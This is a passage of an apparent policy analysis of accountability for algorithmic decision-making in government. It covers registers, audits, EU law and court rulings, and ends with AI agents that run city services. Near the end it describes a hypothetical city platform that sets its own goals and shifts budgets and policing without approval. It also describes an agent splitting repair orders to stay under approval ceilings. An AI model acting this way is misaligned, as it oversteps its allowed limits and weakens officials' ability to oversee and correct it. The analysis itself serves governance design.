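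The deputy head is the department's most senior civil servant, and the Treasury Board is a committee of ministers. Systems that could do more harm need approval from more senior people, and those that could do the most harm need approval from elected politicians. Amsterdam's councillors, by contrast, never voted on Smart Check.

The directive combines named sign-off with some visibility before decisions are made, because departments must also publish the assessment results. Its weakness is that the department that wants the system answers the assessment questions. A team that honestly believes the system's errors are easy to correct will describe them as reversible, and the system may then be rated level II, where no senior official has to approve it and no person has to make the final decision. At levels III and IV a person must make the final decision, but may defer too readily to the system's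 output, a tendency known as automation bias.

Das and colleagues cite a study of 303 automated tools in Canada that found publicly available government assessments for only 4% of them. Some of the tools may not have needed an assessment, so the figure does not measure how many departments broke the rules. Still, anyone looking for a tool's assessment will usually not find one.

### What Canada's register leaves out

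In November 2025, Canada's government released its first federal AI register, which lists 409 systems in 42 departments and agencies. Das and colleagues counted all the entries by user, developer, status and use of personal data, then coded the descriptions by hand using a framework that covers how the algorithm supports decisions, the bureaucratic process around it, and the discretion of the officials who use it. They also treated the absence of a subject as a finding, and called what the entries regularly leave out "bureaucratic silences".

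Government employees are the intended users of 86.3% of the systems, but these systems can also affect people outside government. For example, software that flags travellers for a border officer counts as a system used by government employees.

The border tool, Fuzzy Search, draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system on the register. It produces ranked matches and security flags, but Das and colleagues found almost nothing about how officers review them. The entry does not make clear whether a flag is advice that an officer may ignore, a trigger for compulsory screening, or something in between. If officers may ignore a flag, they have discretion over whom to stop, but if screening is compulsory, that discretion belongs to whoever set the matching rules.

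Another tool highlights "essential details" for officers who review applications to bring in temporary foreign workers. The officer still decides, but someone else has determined which details are essential, and the officer may spend less time on the others. Das and colleagues argue that much of the discretion has moved in this way from the final decision to an earlier stage, when software directs officials' attention. Their conclusion applies equally to the Dutch student-grant office and Rotterdam's fraud scores.

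The register rarely describes how departments train staff to interpret results or notice errors. Many entries don't mention mistakes. According to the entry for a system that checks identity documents, verification is near-instant "when certain criteria are met", but the entry doesn't give the criteria or explain who handles the documents that fail. Almost a quarter of the entries (24.4%) don't specify what data the system uses.

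Das and colleagues conclude that the register presents AI as reliable equipment when it should present decisions that people can challenge. The evidence supports this as a description of the register, but not of the departments. Researchers who read only the entries cannot know whether the border agency has a thorough manual on reviewing flags. Das and colleagues also say their coding is interpretive, and they did not calculate how often different coders would have agreed. The register's omissions would matter less if readers could find the details in published impact assessments, but few are available.

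A longer form would be harder for agencies to fill in. Suppliers built 38.1% of the systems, and a small agency that bought a chatbot may not know how to answer twenty questions about uncertainty. A government could ask for details on discretion only where a system scores, ranks or flags people or their cases. The form would need just three more questions: what officials must do when they receive the output, what happens if they disagree with it, and who set the threshold.

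### New York's annual reports

New York's Local Law 35 of 2021 requires city agencies to report their algorithmic tools every year. For 2025, 58 agencies took part, and 19 of them reported a total of 86 tools, up from 55 the year before. The health department reported the most, with 17. The technology office also added questions to the reporting form about each tool's autonomy and how often staff use it. It did so in response to feedback from residents at four sessions in Queens libraries, each attended by 10 to 30 people.

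The other 39 agencies, including the Department of Buildings, the Department of Probation and the Housing Authority, reported no tools. They may well be right, but the city relies on their word. At a council hearing in October 2024, the technology office's Alex Foard said that agencies certify their own compliance and that his office had no means of independently verifying every submission, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on OTI's role in ensuring agency compliance and accuracy of reports* (2024).

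In 2023 the state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, published an audit of the city's AI governance between January 2019 and November 2022. His staff examined several agencies, including the police, the schools and children's services, and found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches". According to Smart Cities Dive, he recommended that the city adopt a unified framework for AI, identify the gaps in its policies, and introduce policies that would give it an effective governance structure.

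In a follow-up audit dated 27 August 2026, the comptroller found that the city had partly carried out all three by April 2026 but completed none. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city had written definitions of AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI, set up a steering committee and begun to develop a way to assess risks. But agencies went through the risk assessments on a "consultative or voluntary basis", and the city still had no complete inventory of its AI tools, no consistent citywide standards and no formal process for handling public concerns. Smart Cities Dive adds that the city had not finished its requirements for approving tools, procedures for checking data quality, monitoring of accuracy and bias, or definition of acceptable use.

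The unfinished approval rules matter most for accountability. Unless an agency has its own rule, no one in particular has to approve a tool before staff start using it, so no approver could be listed in the register. When something goes wrong, the council can summon the agency's commissioner, but that person may have inherited the tool from an earlier commissioner.

The city's spokesman, Ray Legendre, replied that the city appreciated the comptroller's partnership and was reviewing the recommendations. He pointed out that the March report had documented a record number of tools. That is progress, but it does not address the comptroller's complaint. A list can grow because agencies use more AI, report more honestly, or both, and someone would have to inspect a few agencies to find out. A sample of the 39 that reported nothing would be a good place to start.

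The audit is a better example of accountability than the register. The comptroller questioned the city, judged its answers in public, and came back three years later to see what it had done. That makes him a forum in Bovens's sense, unlike a list on a website. But the city faced only mild consequences, mainly some unflattering press coverage, for leaving all three recommendations unfinished for three years.

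The city council has also tried to create a forum of its own. In November 2025 it passed the GUARD Act, a package of three bills. City & State (2025) counted it as at least the third attempt in six years to regulate the city's use of algorithms. One bill, which passed 48–0, creates an Office of Algorithmic Accountability. According to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024), the office must assess a tool's risks before an agency uses it, take complaints from the public and carry out corrective action. The other two set standards for fairness testing, privacy and independent evaluation, and require a public list of the systems the office has assessed (New York City Council, 2025, describes all three bills).

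These powers would fill most of the gaps the comptroller found. The office was due by June 2026. In July, City Hall said that the work was moving ahead and that the budget funded six positions, but by the time of the audit it had announced nothing more. Six people would oversee 86 reported tools, plus any that agencies have not reported, so they would have to concentrate on a few.

### The UN's advice to cities

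Cities that want to write their own rules can now draw on the *Toolbox for People-Centred Smart Cities in the AI Era*, which two United Nations bodies, the International Telecommunication Union and UN-Habitat, launched in Barcelona on 4 November 2026. It recommends that cities define the public problem before choosing a technology, and assign responsibility at each stage of a project. According to MoveTheNeedle.news's summary of the toolbox, officials who oversee a system need enough understanding to question it, time to do so, and the authority to depart from its output. The evidence from Allegheny County's child-welfare screeners supports all three conditions.

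The toolbox sorts uses of AI with a traffic-light system, setting lighter safeguards for transcription and routine drafting and strict ones for housing, welfare and critical infrastructure. For the strict category, it recommends a human rights impact assessment, an independent review and mandatory consultation with affected groups. A duty to consult would have changed little in Amsterdam, where officials consulted welfare recipients about Smart Check and went ahead against their advice.

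Some drafting, such as Kingsland's fee schedule, belongs in a stricter category than the toolbox assigns it. A city would do better to classify such drafting by how the text is used than by the fact that AI drafted it.

### What the EU will require

The toolbox is guidance, whereas the European Union's AI Act is binding law. Its strictest rules apply to what it calls high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who can receive essential benefits and many of those that police use. Smart Check would probably have counted. A city that uses such a system will have to:

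- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
- keep the logs that the system generates automatically, if the city controls them, for at least six months
- assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it for the first time, covering who might suffer harm, how people will oversee the system and what the city will do if something goes wrong
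- register its use of the system in an EU database.

The oversight duty resembles the UN's advice but sets no minimum time for oversight. In 2026 the EU also weakened a separate, more general duty on staff knowledge. According to the text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), organisations that use AI must now take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy" but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A city can therefore meet the general duty with a course that teaches its staff very little, but it will still need properly trained people to oversee its high-risk systems.

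The logs come closest to a decision record because they show what the system did in particular cases. A log might show when the system scored an applicant and which data it used, but not why an official accepted the score. Six months is also a short time to keep logs, since an applicant may not learn of a problem until later and an appeal can take longer. California requires police to keep an AI's first draft of a report for as long as they keep the report itself, which is a better rule for evidence that someone may need in a dispute.

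The rights assessment could give residents and councillors something to challenge in advance. The 2026 amendments let a city reuse relevant parts of the data protection assessment it already has to make, and require the EU's AI Office to supply a questionnaire. This will save small cities a lot of work. But privacy and fairness are different questions, and a city that mostly copies from its data protection assessment may never ask whether it should score people at all.

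Registration will become compulsory, but this answers only half of Cath and Jansen's criticism, because high-risk systems for law enforcement and migration will go into a section of the database that regulators can check but the public cannot see. A supplier that decides its product is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, must still register it, using a simpler form. Otherwise, outsiders might never learn that the supplier had exempted itself. The European Commission had proposed dropping this duty, but the Parliament and the member states refused, according to Cooley, a law firm.

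Much of the AI in city government falls outside the high-risk rules. A model that ranks building designs is not on the Act's list, so these rules would not have protected Deelstra's courtyard. A chatbot that drafts an ordinance is not on the list either.

The rules for high-risk systems in areas such as benefits and policing were due to apply from 2 August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the compliance problems partly to late technical standards and to national authorities that were slow to set up supervision. The rules will apply to systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

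The amended law seems to give cities until 2 August 2030 to bring their older high-risk systems into compliance, while requiring new ones to comply from the start. The text reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* places the date in a paragraph about systems already on the market or in use before the main rules apply. Cooley's table, however, gives it as the new deadline for all high-risk systems that public authorities use.

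The difference could affect what cities do next year. Suppose two cities each build a model to score benefit applications. One starts using it in November 2027 and has until August 2030 to comply. The other waits until January 2028, perhaps to finish testing for bias, and must comply from the first day. The first city loses its extra time if it significantly changes the model's design, which gives it a reason to put off a redesign that would make the model fairer. Cities that buy their software may get the same extra time even if they buy late. On Cooley's reading, a supplier that lawfully sold one copy of a product before the deadline can keep selling the same design afterwards.

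## Court rulings on who made an automated decision

People who want to challenge an automated decision mostly have to rely on older law, which assumes that an official makes each decision. Judges have therefore had to work out whether anyone decided at all and, if so, who. Courts in Australia, the European Union and Britain have given three different answers. None of the main cases was about a city department, but cities use the same kinds of letters, scores and cameras.

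### The tax letter that nobody read

In late 2014 Joseph Pintarich, an Australian businessman, owed about A$821,000 in income tax and A$335,000 in late-payment interest. His accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest. Ian Celantano, the officer handling the request, discussed it with Pintarich by phone. Celantano wrote in his notes that Pintarich had to pay the tax while the office considered the request. Pintarich remembered Celantano telling him that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with". Pintarich asked for that in writing to take to his bank.

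Celantano typed some details into a template, and the tax office's software produced a letter in the name of the Deputy Commissioner of Taxation. The letter offered to accept a "payout figure" of A$839,115.43, including interest, which was about A$17,000 more than the tax alone. Celantano did not read it before it went out. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later refused to cancel most of the interest and demanded A$344,604.90.

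In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia considered whether the tax office's December letter had cancelled the interest on a debt. If it had, the office could not reverse the decision. All three judges agreed that the natural reading of the letter was that the payment would settle the whole debt. But two of them, Moshinsky and Derrington, ruled that a decision to cancel interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. Celantano, the tax official, wrongly believed he lacked the authority to cancel so much interest. He had never reached a conclusion about it, so nobody had made the decision that the letter expressed.

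The third judge, Kerr, dissented. He would have asked whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would see the result as a decision. Celantano had been given the case, had the authority to decide it and had deliberately used the software to write to Pintarich. Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake and signs it without checking. He thought it would turn administrative law "on its head" if officials could disown such letters by pointing to what had been in their minds. He also found it artificial that the tax office stood by the part of the letter about the payment date while disowning the part about interest.

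Pintarich lost almost everything he had asked for. The office eventually cancelled a small part of the interest, and the court ordered him to pay the office's legal costs. He tried to argue that the letter was a binding contract, or that the office could not go back on a promise he had relied on, but the judges ruled that he raised these points too late. In October 2018 the High Court refused to hear a further appeal. Kerr pointed out that the bank might suffer too, since it had lent the money after seeing the letter.

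The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair but thought such cases would be rare. Huggins (2018) doubted that they would be rare in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, because agencies already sent out automated decisions in bulk. Her criticism is fair, but the ruling is narrower than it may sound. It concerned one power in tax law, and the majority accepted that their test might not suit every legal question. Evidence that an official meant something else will also not usually be easy to produce.

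The more serious problem is that the test gives agencies a reason not to have officials read automated letters before they go out. If Celantano had read the letter and let it go, the tax office would probably have been bound by it. Because he did not, the office was not bound, and Pintarich bore the cost of the mistake. The same test could occasionally help a resident, who might argue that an automated refusal is not a decision because no official considered the application. But even if that argument succeeded, the application would still be undecided and the resident would still have no permit or benefit.

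### Statutes that supply a decision-maker

Australia's parliament had already avoided the problem for some agencies by passing laws under which a computer's output counts as the decision of a named office-holder. According to Huggins, a journalist counted 29 such provisions across 11 federal agencies in 2017. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) report that there were 46 by 2024 in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a University of Technology Sydney submission to the Senate.

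The most ambitious provisions are in a 2026 law on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) explains that an automated action will count "for all purposes" as the action of the chief executive of the agency that runs the scheme, even when it involves exercising discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. A court therefore does not need to look for the mental process that was missing in Pintarich's case.

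The chief executive must first write out the circumstances in which the computer will always answer yes and those in which it will always answer no. A person decides all other cases. The circumstances have to be objective enough for a computer to identify. One example in the memorandum is a claim for cheap, routine equipment that is on an approved list and fits the person's existing plan. The chief executive cannot delegate the power to automate, must arrange any automation in writing, and may replace a result that is not "correct or preferable". People receiving a formal notice will learn that a computer made the decision, and existing rights of appeal remain.

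Like the designers of the Dutch student-grant system, the chief executive exercises discretion once, in advance, for everyone. But here the law specifies who must do it and makes that person answer for it, which is a strong form of named sign-off. The agency must also publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). This gives the public a little notice of a new arrangement, but hardly enough time to get it changed.

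Brennan and colleagues objected to the bill in May. They knew of no earlier Australian law that expressly let a computer exercise discretion, and thought parliament should generally forbid it unless the result clearly benefits the person concerned. They also complained that parliament could not veto the chief executive's instructions to the computer, and that the bill did not guarantee that ordinary staff could depart from a result. Parliament nevertheless passed the bill in August. In October, the Federal Register of Legislation's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Act 2013* (2013) listed some of the changes as not yet in effect.

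Naming the chief executive as the decision-maker gives someone whose claim is refused a decision to appeal and an office-holder to appeal against. It helps less with the practical problem, because the chief executive will never have seen the claim, and a legal fiction does not help anyone find out that the computer used an old address or misread a form.

### Australian reform after Robodebt

The NDIS law alarmed its critics partly because of Robodebt, an automated scheme for recovering welfare payments that began about ten years earlier. The scheme took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly across the year. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first six months, lost their job and then claimed benefits. Averaging would show an income of A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including those in which they truthfully reported earning nothing. The system could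 then treat the benefits as overpaid, and the recipient had to prove otherwise.

The scheme was unlawful. It affected half a million people, and addressing the injustice cost taxpayers about A$2 billion, according to Santow and Sacher (2026). In July 2023, a royal commission recommended, among other things, that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions.

More than three years later there is still no such framework. The government consulted on one in late 2024 and early 2025, and has since put the Attorney-General in charge of developing it, as iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports. In September 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill that would require agencies to tell people when they have automated a decision, let officials override the result, and create a public register under the Commonwealth Ombudsman. The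 government is unlikely to support it because it is still working on its own rules, according to Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026).

Agencies have continued to automate decisions. Since November 2025, a tool has decided how much help older Australians qualify for at home, using information that human assessors collect. The assessors cannot override its decision. Some people whose health had worsened asked for a reassessment and were put in a lower category. By the time of a Senate inquiry, the department had received 834 requests for internal review. The Senate has passed a bill to make the tool support assessors' judgement instead of replacing it, but by July the lower house had not, according to iTnews. The assessors have less recourse than Allegheny County's call screeners, whose supervisors could reject a default.

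### When the score is the decision

The EU has had a rule on automated decisions since the 1990s. The current version, Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects or affects them in a similarly serious way. For years, organisations assumed they could avoid the rule by having a person take the final step.

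The EU's Court of Justice largely closed off that route in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a loan to a woman identified only as OQ after receiving her score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and it gave only a general outline, citing trade secrecy. It added that it merely supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. On this view, the bank had made the decision, but only SCHUFA could explain the score.

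The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A poor SCHUFA score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The court was worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not have got an explanation from the one company able to give it. The judges also read Article 22 as a ban in principle that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains. The ban has exceptions for contracts that require such a decision, for explicit consent, and for decisions that national or EU law authorises with suitable safeguards.

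The ruling places responsibility where much of the choice is made, which neither judges nor legislation did in Australia. Its weakness is that "draws strongly" is vague. A bank that follows the score in almost all cases plainly meets that test, but the court did not say whether one that follows it in 80% or 60% of cases would. Allegheny's supervisors cancelled between a fifth and a third of the investigations that their tool marked as mandatory, so a court might well find that the supervisors, not the model, made the decisions. An organisation could also tell its staff to override a few scores a month for appearances. An override rate reveals little about whether anyone is really checking, as the earlier example of the reviewer with 200 files showed.

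### What explanation the person can demand

In February 2025 the same court considered what SCHUFA and similar companies have to explain. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her credit too poor. The Austrian courts ordered the credit agency to explain the logic behind the assessment. She asked the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the order, to make the agency comply, but the city refused because it thought the agency had already told her enough.

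The court held that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data to reach that result. A complicated formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because she could not understand either. The judges suggested telling her how far different data would have changed the outcome. If the agency thinks this would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, and that body, not the agency, weighs her interest against the company's.

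This comes closer to a useful decision record than anything in a public register. The New York mother whose case a model had picked out for review could learn from the city's list what kind of records the model used, but not which of hers mattered. If the law on automated decisions covered her case, a European in her position could ask what had affected the result and what would have changed it. She would still have to know that a model was involved and request the explanation herself.

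### From credit agencies to city halls

Both European cases concern private companies, but the GDPR applies to public bodies too. If a city buys scores from a supplier that holds its own data and decides how to use them, the supplier is in SCHUFA's position. More often, the supplier only runs the software on the city's behalf, so the city is legally responsible for both the score and the final letter and cannot send a resident to the supplier for an explanation.

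Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the ruling to a public agency within two weeks. The national employment service had developed a system that sorted jobseekers by their chances of finding work, and counsellors were to consider the result when deciding what help to offer. A lower court had found this acceptable because the counsellors made the final decision. In December 2023 the Supreme Administrative Court overturned that judgment and sent the case back, because the sorting could be an automated decision if it largely determined what the counsellors did.

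A city can rarely claim that a resident freely consented to a score, because the resident has nowhere else to apply for a building permit or welfare. It will usually have to rely on the exception for automated decisions permitted by a law that also protects the people affected. Germany's administrative procedure act allows fully automated decisions only where a law provides for them and they leave no room for discretion or judgement. The new Australian rule is almost the reverse, since it lets the chief executive turn a discretion into a list of conditions and automate that list.

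It remains unclear whether Article 22 covers some uses. Amsterdam's Smart Check only chose which welfare applications to investigate. The city could have argued that an investigation is not serious enough to be covered, although it might delay a payment or lead to a visit from an inspector. The police have separate rules under an EU directive. British courts no longer have to follow new EU rulings, and a 2025 act has relaxed Britain's version of Article 22.

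### Facial recognition and too much choice

Britain's most important ruling dealt with the opposite concern, that officials had too much discretion. From 2017 South Wales Police used cameras to scan the faces of passers-by and compare them with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near the cameras in a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and at a protest outside an arms fair the following March. The software quickly deleted the data of anyone it did not match, and an officer looked at each possible match before the police approached anyone.

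In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that the force's use of live facial recognition was unlawful. An interference with privacy must be "in accordance with the law", which requires rules clear enough to keep it from being arbitrary. The force had policies, but they largely let individual officers decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to set up the cameras. One watchlist category covered people "where intelligence is required", which could include nearly anyone.

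The judges asked whether any rule limited the choices made before a stop, rather than whether the software or the officer had decided to stop someone. Better written policies could be enough, without an act of parliament, and the force resumed using the cameras after revising its own. Bridges lost his argument that the scanning had been disproportionate in his case. He received a declaration that the police had acted unlawfully, but no damages.

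He also won on equality grounds. British public bodies must consider how their actions may affect people of different races and sexes, and the force had never properly checked whether its software was less accurate for some groups. The supplier would not reveal what data it had used to train the software. The court had some sympathy for the supplier's commercial reasons but ruled that the force could not delegate its own legal duty. Having an officer check each match did not satisfy the duty either, because people also make mistakes, especially when identifying faces. A city that buys a scoring tool from a supplier that withholds its training data could face the same criticism.

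British judges have been less willing to interfere with the settings of benefits software. In June 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled for four working mothers whose pay dates fell close to the end of the month. The benefits system sometimes counted two months' wages in one month and none in the next, and the court found it irrational for the government not to fix this. But in October 2021, in *R (Pantellerisco) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*, the court let a similar oddity stand. A carer paid every four weeks appeared to earn too little in 11 months of the year, so her benefits were capped. She would have been exempt if her employer had paid the same wages monthly. The court decided that the government could choose a simple method over a fairer one.

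### One refused permit, three answers

Suppose a woman who runs a café in her own name asks the city for permission to put tables outside until 11 pm. A supplier's model predicts noise complaints and gives her application 74 out of 100. The city refuses anything above 70. A clerk clicks "accept", and the software sends a refusal in the name of the head of licensing. The table shows how each of the three approaches would treat her case if it applied in her city.

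| Case | What the court would ask | Likely answer | What she could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pintarich | Did an official reach a conclusion about her application? | No, if the clerk never considered it | A proper decision, which may be another refusal |
| SCHUFA | Did the city draw strongly on the score? | Yes, if it nearly always follows the score | An explanation, and a ruling that the refusal was unlawful if no exception applies |
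| Bridges | Do the rules sufficiently limit who is scored, on what data and with what cut-off? | No, if the licensing team could choose as it liked | A declaration that the scheme is unlawful, which would help later applicants too |

The European answer is the most useful to her. The city might have to tell her that closing at 10 pm would have lowered her score to 66, and she could then apply again or argue that the model is wrong about her street. If she had applied through a company, she might not have this right, because the GDPR protects people, not businesses.

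The British approach would help everyone else more, because the city would have to write down who may set the cut-off and on what grounds. But Bridges won because scanning faces interferes with privacy, and a score based on opening hours and pavement width may not. The equality duty would be easier to use than a privacy claim. An Australian-style statute would make the head of licensing the decision-maker, so the woman would have a refusal she could appeal, but she would learn nothing more about the score.

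The Australian judges' answer is the worst one for her, and it would be even worse if the software had wrongly sent her a permit, because she might buy tables and hire a waiter before finding out that nobody had decided to grant it.

### Should the agency pay, or the person who signed?

None of these courts made an individual official pay. Pintarich sued the holder of an office, OQ's case was against the German state whose data protection regulator had rejected her complaint, and Bridges sued a chief constable as the representative of a police force. It is usually right to hold the agency liable rather than the individual, because the agency can compensate people and it chooses the supplier, the cut-off and how long staff have to check each file.

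A rough calculation shows why that last choice matters. Suppose one refusal in 50 is wrong and costs the applicant €3,000, and that 15 minutes of checking, at €40 an hour, would catch half of these mistakes. Each check costs €10 and prevents an average loss of €30. A city that has to compensate applicants saves money by giving its clerks the 15 minutes. If only the clerk is liable, the city saves €10 a file by skipping the check, and the clerk, who has no power to add the time, becomes the moral crumple zone that Elish described.

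The British Post Office case shows how badly individual liability can go wrong. The Post Office required branch managers to sign off accounts produced by Horizon, a computer system that sometimes showed false shortfalls, and then prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021) the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, and Parliament later cleared hundreds more people. Horizon was ordinary accounting software, but the branch managers were in the same position as any official who has to sign for an output without being able to check how it was produced.

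Agency liability has its own weakness, which is that taxpayers pay. They covered the A$2 billion spent on Robodebt, and the people who designed or defended it did not. In 2024, Australia's public service commissioner found that 12 current and former officials, including two former heads of department, had broken the code of conduct a total of 97 times. But some of the most senior had already left, so ordinary workplace penalties could not be applied to them.

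Individual liability is fairer when the person who signs can easily check the work. In a 2025 case about a homeless man's claim against the London borough of Haringey, a barrister cited five court rulings that did not exist. The High Court did not establish whether AI had invented them, but it referred her to her regulator and warned that lawyers who use AI for research have a duty to check the results against reliable sources. She could have looked up the five cases in a few minutes, whereas a clerk given a score of 74 has no comparable way to check it.

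The agency should therefore compensate the person harmed in every case, without first having to establish whose fault it was. Discipline for individuals should depend on what each could have known and changed. Celantano could have read a one-page letter before it went out, so some criticism of him is fair. But he did not write the template or decide to hold Pintarich to a debt that the office's own letter had told Pintarich he could settle. In the café case, the clerk should answer for ignoring a letter from the owner that contradicted the score, and the head of licensing should answer for the cut-off of 70.

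## AI agents that run city services between human reviews

A court reviewing an automated system needs a specific decision to examine, such as a tax letter or a refused loan, but an AI agent may not produce one. An agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each step. An agent that managed road repairs could read a resident's report of a pothole, check it against a road survey, rank it, send a crew, rearrange the week's jobs when it rained, and close the report. If the crew came two months late, any of those steps might have caused the delay, and the agent might have changed the ranking thirty times in the meantime.

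Software agents already monitor traffic and adjust signals in Maricopa County, Arizona, and Alexandria, Virginia, according to the American Planning Association. NASCIO, the association of US state technology chiefs, counted eight states with agents in regular use in its 2026 report *Beyond Generation*. NASCIO expects agents to be adopted gradually. A chatbot that answers questions would get permission to file a help ticket, then to guide an application from start to finish, and eventually to contact residents before they ask for anything. Employees would go from doing the work to approving it, and then to handling only the exceptions. Sometimes the tool stays the same and only its permissions grow, so a city may never formally decide to start using an agent.

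Requiring a named official to sign off on each decision works poorly for agents that act continuously. If a city has 200 junctions with traffic lights and an agent adjusts each of them every two minutes, it makes 144,000 adjustments a day, or one every 0.6 seconds. No official could approve them all, and few of them matter individually. California's signature rule for police reports is more workable because each signature covers a single document that the officer can read.

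*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government AI into five types, from hand-coded rules to agents. Allegheny County's screening tool belongs to the second type, models that learn from data but whose logic an expert can inspect. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that because agents make it harder to trace an outcome to one person's decision, someone has to monitor an agent while it is running and be able to stop it.

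### Santoro's city platform

*Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) illustrates the danger with an invented company, Zenith Urban Intelligence, which sells a mid-sized city a single platform to coordinate traffic, energy, sanitation, public safety and budgets. It works well at first, so the city authorises an update that lets the platform set its own intermediate goals. The platform then balances costs, environmental targets and performance without anyone approving each decision.

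Over time, spending on infrastructure shifts towards neighbourhoods that already do well, and electricity prices begin to vary. The platform sends more police to areas with more recorded incidents. The extra officers record more incidents there, so the platform sends still more police. No single adjustment is clearly wrong, because each one serves a goal the city set. Together, the adjustments widen existing differences between neighbourhoods. No official chose this outcome, and none can fully explain how the platform made its trade-offs.

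Each step can be very small. Suppose a city spends €10 million a year on roads, split equally between a northern and a southern district. Repairs are slightly cheaper in the north, so each month an agent moves 1% of the south's remaining budget to the north. The first move is worth €50,000 a year, and later ones are smaller. After three years the south's budget is €5 million × 0.99³⁶, or about €3.5 million, and the north's is about €6.5 million. A manager who had to approve every change above €100,000 would not have reviewed any of these moves.

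Santoro uses the term "oversight fallacy" for the mistake of focusing accountability on visible results when the important choices were made earlier, as the system was designed and authorised. More reviewers will not help if they see only the outputs of a system that is working as designed. He also distinguishes administrative errors, such as poor calibration, from political ones, such as never deciding how to weigh fairness between neighbourhoods against efficiency. By the time residents complain to elected politicians, the platform's priorities are already in place.

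Santoro's argument fits traffic signals better than Allegheny County's tool, which he also describes as a form of delegated authority, because supervisors there often overrode the tool. He also underrates later checks when he says that audits come too late. After one year, an auditor comparing the two road budgets would find that the south had lost about €570,000, which nobody would notice by checking individual repair orders. The Zenith story also includes one obvious decision, to authorise the update, and the council could ask whoever made it to explain why.

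### Four kinds of limit

Santoro proposes setting limits, which he calls guardrails, before a system starts work. He describes four kinds, and the table gives an invented rule of each for a road-repair agent.

| Limit on | What it controls | Rule for a road-repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | What the system may optimise | Prevent as much damage and injury as possible for the money, but keep the average wait in each district within 20% of the city average |
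| Data | What data it may use, and on what conditions | Use road surveys less than six months old, and never rank a street by complaints alone |
| Autonomous action | When it may act without a person | Order repairs costing up to €5,000; an engineer must approve anything larger and any closure of a bus route |
| Retraining and monitoring | When people must review, update or pause it | Pause if more than 5% of repairs fail within six months, or if a district's share of the budget moves more than 3 percentage points from what the council approved |

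In the earlier example, the last rule would have paused the agent in its seventh month, when the south's share fell to 46.6%. The data rule exists because some neighbourhoods complain more than others. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that residents' own AI agents could greatly increase the number of requests that governments receive, which would make complaints an even worse guide to road conditions.

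Under the €5,000 rule, no engineer would see a €12,000 job if an agent split it into three orders, perhaps only because small jobs are easier to schedule. The city should therefore apply the ceiling to the total cost of all orders for the same stretch of road within, say, 90 days. NASCIO also recommends spending ceilings, along with minimal access to other systems, human approval for transferring money or deleting data, and tamper-proof logs. Its main concern is security, because an attacker who manipulates an agent can do damage in several systems before anyone notices.

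Santoro would have legislatures and regulators set minimum requirements, including prohibitions, due process and transparency. City leaders and agencies would turn these into rules for each use, and suppliers would have to show that their systems follow those rules before they could win a contract.

A named official can approve an agent's limits, even though no one can approve its every action. An article in CDO Magazine proposes a one-page "duty statement" for each agent, which staff would write before any code. It would list what the agent may decide, what it must pass to a person and what is off limits, and name an owner who answers for the agent's mistakes. The article recommends tying these responsibilities to a job instead of an individual, so that they remain in place when staff leave. The city would then also need to record who held the job and when, so that people could find whoever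 approved the €5,000 ceiling and ask why they chose it.

### What procurement can catch

Santoro describes procurement as the point at which a government formally delegates public authority into a system's design. Procurement is a good time to insist on limits because the supplier still wants the contract. The city could test each bidder's agent on a few hundred old repair requests, including some expensive jobs and some on bus routes, and reject any agent that acted without the required approval. The contract could guarantee the city access to the agent's logs and settings, and a way to stop the agent without the supplier's help.

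However, suppliers often help write the limits. ServiceNow, a software company, tells customers to set up its IT support agent with one of its experts, who helps configure the "confidence thresholds" and governance. A confidence threshold is how sure the software must be before it acts alone, so whoever sets it decides how much the agent can do without a human. Because the expert knows the product far better than city staff do, the staff may simply accept the number the expert suggests. A named city official should approve that number.

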